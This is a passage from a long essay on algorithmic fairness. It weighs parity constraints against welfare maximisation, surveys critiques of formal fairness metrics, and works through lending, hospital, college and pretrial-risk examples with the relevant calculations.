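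The dominance result is strong, but it depends on which preferences count. The theorem leaves out the preferences of people who care whether equally able applicants have equal chances, and not only how prepared and diverse the class is. It also doesn't apply when colleagues rank applicants within a group differently, as they would if only some of them thought a score of 1300 from a poor school was more impressive than 1350 from a rich one.

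The theorem also shows only that a better policy exists, not that the college would choose it. Without a constraint, a college that cared only about preparation could admit fewer disadvantaged students than it would under equalised odds.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues have an example that points both ways. A hospital programme for patients with complex needs has about 1,000 places, and a model predicts who will have high medical costs. (Cost is a doubtful stand-in for medical need.) Using synthetic data that closely follow real records, they compared two policies:

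| | Equal false negative rates | Highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled patients who have high costs | 747 | 758 |
| Enrolled patients who are Black | 113 | 205 |

The constraint did worse on both counts. Black patients had high costs more often, so the model missed a smaller share of them, and equalising the error rates meant raising the threshold for enrolling them. But among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had high costs less often, and the same constraint enrolled more of them than the unconstrained policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that many policies would also have enrolled more Black women, and that nobody has explained why the one with equal error rates is the best of them.

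### When more approvals count as a benefit

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied a classifier with a limit on the gap between groups, and measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who received a positive decision. They proved that a stricter limit can leave both groups with fewer positive decisions and make the classifier fit the data less well, and they demonstrated the effect on a standard dataset. Someone who always prefers the classifier with the smaller gap will therefore sometimes choose one that leaves both groups worse off.

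This result shows that the effect can happen, but not how often. The constraint in their study also applies to a proxy for parity that is easier to compute, so the proxy may be partly responsible for the result. They argue that many similar constraints behave the same way.

Their measure of welfare matters more here. It counts every approval as a benefit, so the 100 extra loans in the earlier example would make the group better off. With stakes of +1 and −2, the same loans make it 50 units worse off. Both calculations are correct, and repayment data can't determine which one to use.

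### What justifies the numbers?

Anyone with the numbers can calculate expected benefit too, so the argument against optimising parity automatically also applies to it. Suppose a default harms the borrower by 0.5 units instead of 2. The 100 extra loans then produce a gain of 25 units, and the example now supports equalising selection rates. A lender would need evidence of how default affects people's lives, and a way to compare that harm with what a loan lets them do.

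Hu and Chen prove that for any set of decisions a classifier makes, there are weights on people's welfare that make those decisions optimal. Suppose a training course has one place, which would be worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Giving it to Ben maximises the weighted total if his welfare counts at least three times as much as Ana's. A claim that a system maximises social welfare therefore means little until someone defends the weights. Hu and Chen conclude, more hopefully, that working out the implied weights lets people see whose welfare a system favours.

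Maximising benefit also requires deciding whose benefit to count, since a company that says it maximises expected utility may mean only its own. If a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it does best by lending only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It will then refuse people with a 75% chance, even though a loan would probably help them. A lender that charges high fees might lose little on a default and profit from loans that hurt the average borrower.

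In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving separate utilities to the decision maker, the people it decides about, and a social planner who judges how benefits are distributed across groups. They chose the values for their experiments themselves and wrote that these were "not intended as normative prescriptions". The caveat is sensible, but anyone who wants to use the method still has to find better values.

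### Does distribution matter in itself?

Even if people agree on how much each person benefits, they still have to decide how to combine those benefits. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) proposes social welfare functions, which turn everyone's benefits into one number, as a broader approach to fairness than statistical parity. A utilitarian function adds the benefits up, while one inspired by John Rawls counts only the benefit of whoever has the least.

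Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans. It has 100 applicants in group A, each with a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 in group B, each with an 80% chance. All 200 applicants are above the two-thirds threshold. With the original stakes, a loan is worth 0.7 on average to someone in A and 0.4 to someone in B.

| Loans | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
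| 50 to each group | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| 36 to A, 64 to B | 25.2 | 25.6 | 50.8 |

A utilitarian chooses the first row, and someone who wants the worse-off group to have as much as possible chooses the third. The second row satisfies demographic parity, but its total is 15 units lower than the first row's. No row dominates another, because switching between any two gives one group more and the other less. The lower total is therefore a reason to reject parity only for someone who already thinks that the total matters more than how the groups share it.

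This differs from the case in which parity required 100 harmful loans. There, the group that was supposed to gain lost 50 units, so even someone who cared only about that group would object. The argument for maximising benefit is much stronger when parity hurts the people it is meant to help than when it moves a benefit from one group to another. Hu and Chen accept that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality.

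Distribution matters within groups too. In the hospital example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest giving places to the patients whose health would improve most. They found almost no correlation (0.05) between a patient's estimated improvement and their number of chronic conditions. Choosing patients by expected improvement could therefore do much more good overall while passing over many of the sickest. Someone who thinks the sickest have the strongest claim to care would object even if the estimates were perfect.

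### Putting the trade-off in the open

Defenders of this approach can accept that the numbers are debatable, but reply that people can argue about a trade-off more easily when they can see it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that software which automatically makes a model "fair" can hide what is given up to satisfy the constraint and keep people from noticing better options. They compare designing an algorithm to making policy, and cite surveys that asked Americans how programmes should balance competing goals when allocating government benefits.

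Gupta and colleagues want the people involved to see the whole frontier before they choose a policy. In a dataset of German loan applicants, they allowed a different threshold for each group. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility if the planner wanted the worse-off group to do as well as possible, but less than 75% if the planner wanted no gap between groups. The lender's loss therefore depends heavily on which idea of fairness the planner chooses, which people would not learn from a general claim that fairness lowers the lender's utility.

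*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every policy on such a frontier applies a threshold to people's chance of success, and the threshold can differ by group. The frontier gives regulators a benchmark, because no system using the same information can do better. A company that claims it could not have reduced a gap without losing money would have to show that it was already on the frontier.

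But depending on the utilities and the fairness measure, the best rule for a group can be to approve the people who are least likely to succeed and refuse the rest. A reliable borrower refused under such a rule would have good reason to complain, even though the rule was Pareto-optimal.

The defenders are right that an explicit trade-off is easier to contest than a hidden one, but a parity constraint can also be explicit if whoever imposes it publishes what is lost and who loses it. A graph of the frontier helps people argue only about the quantities on its axes. If a college plots preparation against diversity, an applicant who thinks that equally able people should have equal chances will first have to persuade the college to plot something else.

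## The case against letting any formula settle what is fair

A lender that equalises approval rates and a college that maximises a weighted sum of preparation and diversity both use a formula to settle part of a moral question. Some lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists object to this whatever the formula. Their objection can mean that no formula is enough to show that a decision is fair, or it can mean the much stronger claim that institutions should not use such formulas at all. The critics have good arguments for the weaker claim, but those arguments support the stronger one only in some settings.

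### Five traps

Programmers learn to treat a component as a black box, with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit is a mistake when the subject is fairness, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, not of the software inside them. They describe five traps:

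- **Framing:** modelling too little of the system that is supposed to be fair.
- **Portability:** reusing a tool in a setting that differs from the one it was built for.
- **Formalism:** treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** never considering that the best answer may involve no technology.

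Courts illustrate the framing trap when a tool recommends whom to detain and a judge decides. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30% of harmless white defendants and 30% of harmless Black defendants. The judge overrules half of these recommendations for white defendants and a tenth of them for Black defendants, and never detains anyone the tool would release. The court then detains 15% of harmless white defendants and 27% of harmless Black defendants, although the vendor can truthfully claim that its tool has equal false positive rates.

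The portability trap arises because software is easy to reuse, which is usually a strength. The same kind of classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work, and many fairness methods are similarly general, so a designer can choose a definition and apply it to any classifier. But each method assumes something about the world. One may assume that the records are close to the truth, and another that the groups are alike in what matters, whatever the records show. The first assumption might be reasonable for loan repayments and false for arrests. Selbst and colleagues think that even two courts may have local concerns too different for one tool, and that calling software "fair" encourages people to reuse it where its assumptions fail.

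The formalism trap has two parts. People cannot use mathematics alone to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, as the impossibility results suggest. Selbst and colleagues also doubt that any mathematical definition could be adequate, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable. An employer that fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law, while one that fires her for another reason may not, although the outcome is the same. Which distinctions are wrong depends on a society's history. People in a democracy also keep arguing about what counts as discrimination, so a programmer who writes one answer into code takes a side, often without public debate. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the dispute over COMPAS to people using "fairness" to mean different things.

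The procedural point is strong against metrics that measure only outcomes. Contestability is a weaker reason to avoid formulas, since a statute also fixes a definition until someone amends it, and a published formula may be easier to challenge than an unwritten practice. Selbst and colleagues say that designers can avoid the formalism trap without rejecting mathematics. They want designers to ask whose problem each definition solves and who had no say in choosing it.

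### Looking beyond a single decision

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that the impossibility results force a choice between kinds of unfairness only when reformers look at a single decision point, such as a judge's decision to detain or release someone. Green calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, also considers why the groups differ and what happens to the people who receive the unfavourable decision.

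Green's argument is clearest for a perfect risk tool, one that predicted every outcome in the Broward County data correctly. Such a tool would satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, but a court that detained everyone the tool labelled high risk would still jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones, because those are the groups' base rates. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, and argues that the court would in effect punish Black communities for the conditions they had been forced to live in. Demographic parity would reveal the gap, but it would not show whether detention was the right response.

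Green argues that the conflict between metrics is troubling when members of an oppressed group are more likely to have a trait that counts against people, and when the institution harms those who have it. He proposes a reform for each. The "relational response" reduces the difference between the groups, for example through better access to education and housing, which can reduce crime. The "structural response" reduces the harm of being judged high risk. Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. A court could also offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail.

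Calling these reforms an "escape" overstates what they achieve, because the theorems hold for anyone who makes imperfect predictions about groups with different base rates, however broad their view of society. Suppose a county replaces detention with counselling and has 100 places for 300 high-risk defendants. It still has to choose among them, and its mistakes can still affect one group more than another. But a mistake now deprives someone of a counselling place instead of their freedom, a large improvement that no adjustment to the risk tool could have produced. Green is right that debates about metrics can distract people from such options. His reforms may take years, though, and a judge with a hearing tomorrow still needs a way to decide. Green accepts formal methods where neither of his two conditions holds.

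### How the groups came to differ

Theorists of structural injustice object to comparing outcomes between groups even when the comparison covers a whole institution. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) defines structural injustice as circumstances in which social practices, structures or the environment reinforce and compound earlier injustice. Such injustice can outlast the people who caused it. Redlining, for instance, channelled Black American households into particular neighbourhoods, and race and neighbourhood remain strongly correlated. A gap between Black and white applicants does not reveal its cause, and it averages over people in very different circumstances. One Black woman may have good hospitals nearby while another has poor access to care, which she shares with her white neighbour.

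*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing systems that have similar disparities between groups. One uses cameras to detect crimes in progress and sends patrols. The other predicts crime from historical patterns shaped by injustice. The paper finds the second more troubling because its data would not be useful evidence in a just world, whereas a camera would still record a crime. It acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly how, or even whether, the two differ in fairness. But anyone who shares the intuition would need to justify it by something other than the disparities, since these are similar in both systems.

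Correcting for race alone can also miss people harmed by injustice. Tang and colleagues model a college that admits students from a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are more likely than majority applicants to come from the poor region. Applicants' preparation depends on their region, but race makes no difference to it within a region. Tang and colleagues argue that a policy based only on race can then create new structural injustice. For example, it could favour a minority applicant from the rich region over a majority applicant from the poor one, although only the second went to a bad school. This argument depends on race making no difference within a region. If teachers in the rich region discriminated against minority pupils, the first applicant would also have a claim to redress.

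Tang and colleagues object to what is measured rather than to measurement itself. They want auditors to measure "social determinants", such as school funding per pupil, before anyone tries to correct a model. A postcode does not count, because it is an administrative label rather than a measure of any real condition. This matters in practice because a government can improve an area's schools but not its postcode. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) goes further in defence of metrics. It quotes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who found that algorithmic fairness in its current scope does not accommodate structural injustice, and replies that the metrics are meant to capture such injustice, as far as a system's data can show it. That is a large qualification, since the causes of the injustice are often missing from the data.

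### When prediction itself is the problem

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise predictive optimisation as a whole class of systems. These systems use machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals, and someone then makes decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. Admitting everyone above a fixed test score doesn't count, and neither does training a model to imitate the college's admissions officers.

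Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child welfare. They make seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Extra support does little for a student who is likely to leave because they are moving to another city |
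| The target variable differs from what people care about | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests |
| The training data don't match the people the tool assesses | Some places that use one pretrial tool have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
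| Changing the algorithm can't remove the cause of a gap between groups | Unequal base rates force metrics to conflict |
| Proper appeals cost much of the time that automation saves | None of the eight tools seems to offer a satisfactory way to contest a decision |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement |

The first objection also applies to the proposal to estimate risk accurately and then maximise benefit, because finding out who would benefit from a decision usually requires an experiment or further assumptions about causes.

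Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate". They argue that developers should have to show that a tool avoids these problems, rather than campaigners having to prove harm one tool at a time. The paper's website lists 27 questions for developers to answer. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues instead write that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms". They see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday, but demand more of a tool that imposes a severe burden on people who have no alternative, such as one used to decide on pretrial detention.

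Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for all seven of their objections to each of the eight tools they studied, though for Velogica, a life insurance tool, all of it is partial or circumstantial. They chose the tools partly for their importance and available documentation, so the study shows that these problems are common among prominent tools, not that every tool has them. A tool can also fall short of its developer's claims and still do better than whatever it replaces. They acknowledge that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. Even so, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, because they chose the target and usually hold the data that others would need to test it.

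### Fairness theatre in a college

Many institutions buy their predictions and can't change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such an institution can achieve by adjusting a model's outputs. They studied early-warning systems, which colleges use to flag new students who may not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them.

They used 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. Since they could not experiment on the vendor's model, they trained a replica and treated it as if a contract prevented them from changing it. They tested six fixes on 42,138 held-out records. A positive prediction means the student is expected to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. Before any fix, the calibrated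 model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones.

| Fix | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Adjusts one threshold for everyone | Small changes that left most of the gaps |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates scores separately for each group | Changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions according to group | Widened the residency gap in predicted success from 16 to 21 points |
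| Bias scores | Flips predictions with high estimated bias | Nearly equalised true positive rates by gender, but false positive rates rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that a second model identifies as biased | Widened the residency gap from 16 to 20 points |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets group thresholds so that about half of each group is predicted to succeed | Brought the groups close together, but flagged about half of all students |

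The bias-score method is the clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which the metrics on a dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. When they applied the method to gender, it changed 4,842 predictions. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of these changes removed a student who would not succeed from the advisers' list. The gap between women's and men's false positive rates also shrank, from 15.5 to 10.3 points, but both rates rose, the lower one by more. A dashboard with only the gaps would have shown improvement on both kinds of error.

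The last method in the table failed in the opposite way. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half of the students would give each adviser about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term, too many for the list to help anyone decide whom to see first.

Two methods widened the residency gap because McConvey and colleagues' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. When the researchers set the reject-option method to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success, the gap fell to 8.6 points, although the false positive rate for domestic students rose from 44% to 50%. Under the same rule, the bias-mitigation method changed nothing. These failures are evidence against a careless default more than against metrics, but a college that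 buys a finished product might never learn about the default.

Very small groups caused another problem. The reject-option method raised the true positive rate for students of unknown gender from 67% to 72%. The published rates fit a group of 18 students who succeeded and 24 who did not, so the method correctly predicted success for only one more student. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends replacing comparisons of single numbers with statistical tests that show when a group is too small to support a conclusion. Such tests are a good formal remedy for this fault in a formal method, but they cannot help the 42 students in this group.

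McConvey and colleagues do not expect the replica's exact error rates to carry over to a vendor's system. Their study covers one college, counts students who transfer elsewhere as failures, and has no data on whether contact with an adviser helps. They still see a use for metrics. They want contracts to set fairness thresholds alongside rights to audit and retrain the model, and they think measured trade-offs could inform student boards with authority over the criteria. They describe their findings as "motivating" further work on fairness.

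### What would decide instead

A college that abandoned its early-warning system would still have too few advisers, so someone would have to choose which students they contact. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased, and that people can make decisions without ever stating their goals. Written rules are more predictable, but they can be crude, and organised groups can lobby for favourable categories. For some scarce goods, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, which select at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. This is more honest than claiming to rank people whom nobody can rank accurately. But a lottery is also a formula, and someone has to justify the minimum standard and the equal chances.

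Human discretion can also produce the disparities that critics find in algorithms. Under stop-and-frisk, US police officers stopped and searched people on the street largely at their own discretion. Green notes that statistical analyses helped document how the practice subjugated minorities and supported campaigns to change or abolish it. Each officer could offer a reason for each stop, and the pattern became visible only when people counted the stops. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) similarly notes that one unfunded loan reveals little, but many in the same groups or regions suggest a systemic problem.

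Other critics also rely on group statistics. Wang and colleagues call fairness criteria "only diagnostics", but credit the COMPAS investigation with giving people a new view of racism in criminal justice. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit can certify an unjust policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's objective. They say that group error rates "remain important", but would add questions about who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

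Most of these critics would keep metrics as reports or alarms, but not as decision rules. Some of their arguments support leaving a formula out of a particular decision altogether. Selbst and colleagues advise against building a system when the stakes are high and nobody understands the setting well enough to predict whether it will help or harm. That is a good reason for a court not to adopt an untested risk tool, but it does not show that the court's judges are fairer without one. Finding that out would require comparing whom they detain with and without the tool.

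## The moral choices a fixed formula contains

Before anyone can apply a formula, someone has to decide what to predict, which groups to compare and how to weigh one kind of mistake against another, and different choices favour different people. The formula then gives the same answer to everyone with the same inputs, which makes decisions consistent and can make it seem neutral. Northpointe's documentation for COMPAS calls the tool's approach "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending". Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote that description and reject it, because the tool's designers had to make assumptions that they could have made differently.

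### What to predict

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The tool calculated each patient's risk score from insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

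The programme was meant for people with great medical needs, but the tool predicted the cost of their care. Its scores were well calibrated for cost but not for health. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to problems such as mistrust and doctors' bias. The tool therefore meets the same fairness criterion for one outcome and fails it for the other, and the criterion does not determine which outcome to use.

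Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off to 46.5%.

The researchers produced this rise by swapping patients in a simulation, not by training a new model, although Ragnedda and Ruiu describe it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the researchers did train new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled the share, a smaller rise than in the simulation.

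Either target can be reasonable, depending on whether a hospital mainly wants to find expensive patients or sick ones. The group that the cost model ranked as highest-risk accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all chronic conditions. The group that the model of chronic conditions ranked as highest-risk accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of chronic conditions.

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this problem. They call the thing people care about, such as need for care, a construct, and they infer it from things they can observe, such as spending. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

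| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | People with high incomes usually do have high social status |
| Content | Do they cover the construct, and only the construct? | The cost of care reflects access to care as well as health |
| Convergent | Do they agree with established measures of the same thing? | One model gave a teacher a low score despite excellent reviews |
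| Discriminant | Do they pick up something else? | Few of the patients selected by cost were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that went unused? | Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers expect of the construct? | Income links status to health, but misses wealthy students with low incomes |
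| Consequential | What happens when people use them? | Sick Black patients miss out on extra help |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and as something people have to argue for. An audit that compares predicted costs with actual costs would not test most of these aspects of validity, even if its arithmetic were accurate.

### Whom to compare

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and invites these numbers to interview:

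| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The employer satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. But a Black woman is a third as likely to get an interview as a Black man, and a white man is a third as likely as a white woman. As with pooling across jobs, these opposite gaps cancel out in the totals.

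An auditor could compare every combination of attributes, but the groups soon become small. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, so 2,000 applicants would average 50 per group. If everyone had a 50% chance of selection, luck alone would often move the selection rate in a group of 50 by ten points or more. Ferrara found that metrics with fixed cut-offs often flag gaps in such groups that are essentially noise, while missing substantial gaps in larger groups. The tests he recommends, which use Bayesian methods for small groups, estimate the smallest gap the data could reveal for a group of a given size. They can't show which combinations matter enough to justify collecting more data.

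Someone also has to decide who belongs to each group. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black at all, and as white only if they named no other race or ethnicity. That rule was reasonable for their question, but a different one could have given different gaps between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach point out that understandings of race and gender vary between cultures and over time. They prefer to let people report their own race and gender, and warn that guessing these from other data is likely to cause harm.

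### Whether to subtract or divide

Once an auditor has two selection rates, there are two obvious ways to compare them. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5. Fairness researchers often treat a difference below ten points as acceptable, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes as a research convention and not a legal standard. That convention and the four-fifths rule can disagree in both directions:

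| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio | Difference below 10 points | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | Pass | Fail |
| 60% and 49% | 11 points | 0.82 | Fail | Pass |

The ratio also depends on which outcome people count. If 2% of one group and 1% of another get a scholarship, the ratio of those rates is 2. The rates of not getting one are 98% and 99%, and their ratio is 0.99. *Race and Mortality Revisited*, an article on measuring health disparities, notes that the difference between the two groups' rates is the same size whichever outcome is counted. It adds that differences, like ratios, tend to change as an outcome becomes more or less common.

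The choice between measuring a difference and measuring a ratio can determine whether inequality seems to be rising or falling. Suppose the rate of a disease falls from 10% to 6% in one group and from 5% to 2% in another. The difference has shrunk from five percentage points to four, but the first group's risk has risen from twice the second's to three times the second's. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* warns that studies which present only one measure could bias people's judgements, and notes that reviews of the subject usually recommend presenting both.

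*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios on the grounds that differences understate disparities when the outcome is rare. A scholarship applicant whose chance is half that of someone in another group might well agree. But the difference shows how many people a gap affects. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 2% and 1% mean 100 fewer scholarships for the second group, while rates of 60% and 49% mean 1,100 fewer. A lender that only publishes its results can report both measures, but if it builds its model to satisfy a limit, it has to choose one or set a limit on each.

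Someone also has to choose how large a measured disparity can be and still count as fair. *Fair Enough?* (2023) asks what grounds there are for that choice. A significance test can show that a gap is probably not due to chance, but a real gap can still be too small to matter.

### How bad each mistake is

A model that gives probabilities needs a cut-off before it can give a yes or a no, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a false positive costs c(FP), and a false negative costs c(FN). For someone with probability p of being positive:

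1. Treating them as positive is a mistake if they are negative, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c(FP).
2. Treating them as negative is a mistake if they are positive, so the expected cost is p × c(FN).
3. Treating them as positive is better when p × c(FN) is greater than (1 − p) × c(FP).

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

t = c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a needless test, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and doctors should test everyone with at least a 10% risk. The same formula gives the two-thirds cut-off in the earlier lending example, where a loan that ends in default is twice as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid.

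The formula also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%. His choice implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A cut-off of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, even if nobody intended that. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a clinical paper on detecting the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA, uses 0.5 as a "neutral" reference point and states that this weights the two errors equally and is not a universal boundary for treatment. A doctor who is more worried about missing an infection would not consider equal weights neutral.

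The cut-off can also determine whether a lender satisfies a fairness metric. In the two-group lending example, the model gave scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in group A, and 0.5 and about 0.06 in group B. With a cut-off of 0.3, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group and satisfies equalised odds. With a cut-off of 0.6, it still approves 80% of those who would repay in A but none in B, so it no longer satisfies equalised odds. The scores and applicants are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the cut-off, which depends on a judgement about how bad a default is.

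People who disagree about the costs can still compare models. Decision curve analysis does this by calculating a model's net benefit at many different cut-offs:

Net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a model applied to 1,000 men finds 80 cancers and leads to 200 unnecessary biopsies. With a cut-off of 20%, each unnecessary biopsy counts a quarter as much as a detected cancer, so the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.03. If one model has the highest net benefit at every cut-off that anyone considers reasonable, people can agree to use it without agreeing on how to weigh unnecessary biopsies against detected cancers.

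### How much a smaller gap is worth

Engineers often combine accuracy and fairness by training a model to minimise a sum:

error + λ × gap

Here error is the share of people the model gets wrong, gap is the difference between groups on some metric, and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. With λ = 0.5, closing a gap of ten percentage points reduces the sum by 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05. Minimising the sum therefore favours closing the gap even if error rises by up to five percentage points, which is 500 extra errors among 10,000 people. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 100 extra errors, and with λ = 2 it is 2,000.

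Whether a given λ is acceptable depends on what the errors are. Causing 500 unnecessary job interviews might be acceptable if it closes the gap, but few people would accept 500 unnecessary detentions. The sum also counts a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, as does a cut-off of 0.5.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue against relying on any single number in this way. They prefer to set boundaries, as laws do, and react when someone crosses them. This avoids choosing λ, but a boundary still determines how many extra errors to accept for a smaller gap. A rule that the gap must not exceed five points requires reducing a six-point gap to five regardless of how many extra errors result, but gives no reason to accept even one extra error to reduce the gap from five points to zero.

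### Who counts as similar

One might hope to avoid the choices about groups by comparing individuals. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every two people x and y

M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x. D measures how much two people's probabilities differ, and d measures how different the people are. The requirement rules out some abuses that group metrics miss, such as filling one group's quota at random.

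The philosopher Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, illustrates the rule with two college applicants from the same high school who have similar grades and test scores, one from a less wealthy family. If d ignores wealth, the distance between them might be 0.01. A system that scores them 0.9 and 0.7 then treats them too differently, because the gap of 0.2 exceeds 0.01. But this verdict depends on the prior judgement that family wealth should not matter.

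Fleisher argues that this makes individual fairness circular as a definition of fairness. He compares two universities whose systems both take race into account when predicting which applicants will succeed. One system favours white applicants because racism on campus makes it harder for Black students to do well. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible test bias and unequal access to preparation, so that a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each system can satisfy the formula with a suitable choice of d. To say that one is worse, we need the view the formula was supposed to supply about which uses of race are fair.

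A defender could reply that d is still useful for combining moral judgements and checking that a system follows them consistently. Fleisher finds this use promising where a coherent measure exists. Some researchers try to learn d by asking many people which individuals are similar. Fleisher warns that averaging the answers removes random errors but leaves biases that most respondents share.

Fleisher's other main objection is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. An admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still can't choose, although it clearly prefers Claire's new application to her old one.

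Fleisher infers that Bridget's distance from each version of Claire must be close to zero, say 0.01, while the distance between the two versions of Claire is larger, say 0.05. But distances must obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two versions of Claire can't exceed 0.02, the total distance via Bridget.

The weak step is inferring a small distance from a hard choice, since two people can be hard to choose between precisely because they are very different. If Bridget is far from both versions of Claire, the triangle inequality holds. But individual fairness would then allow the college to give Bridget and Claire very different chances of admission, although the committee has no reason to favour either. So the example is a problem for individual fairness even if it does not prove that a distance is impossible. Fleisher would still use individual fairness alongside group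 metrics and treat clear violations as evidence of unfairness.

### A total that accuracy can shrink

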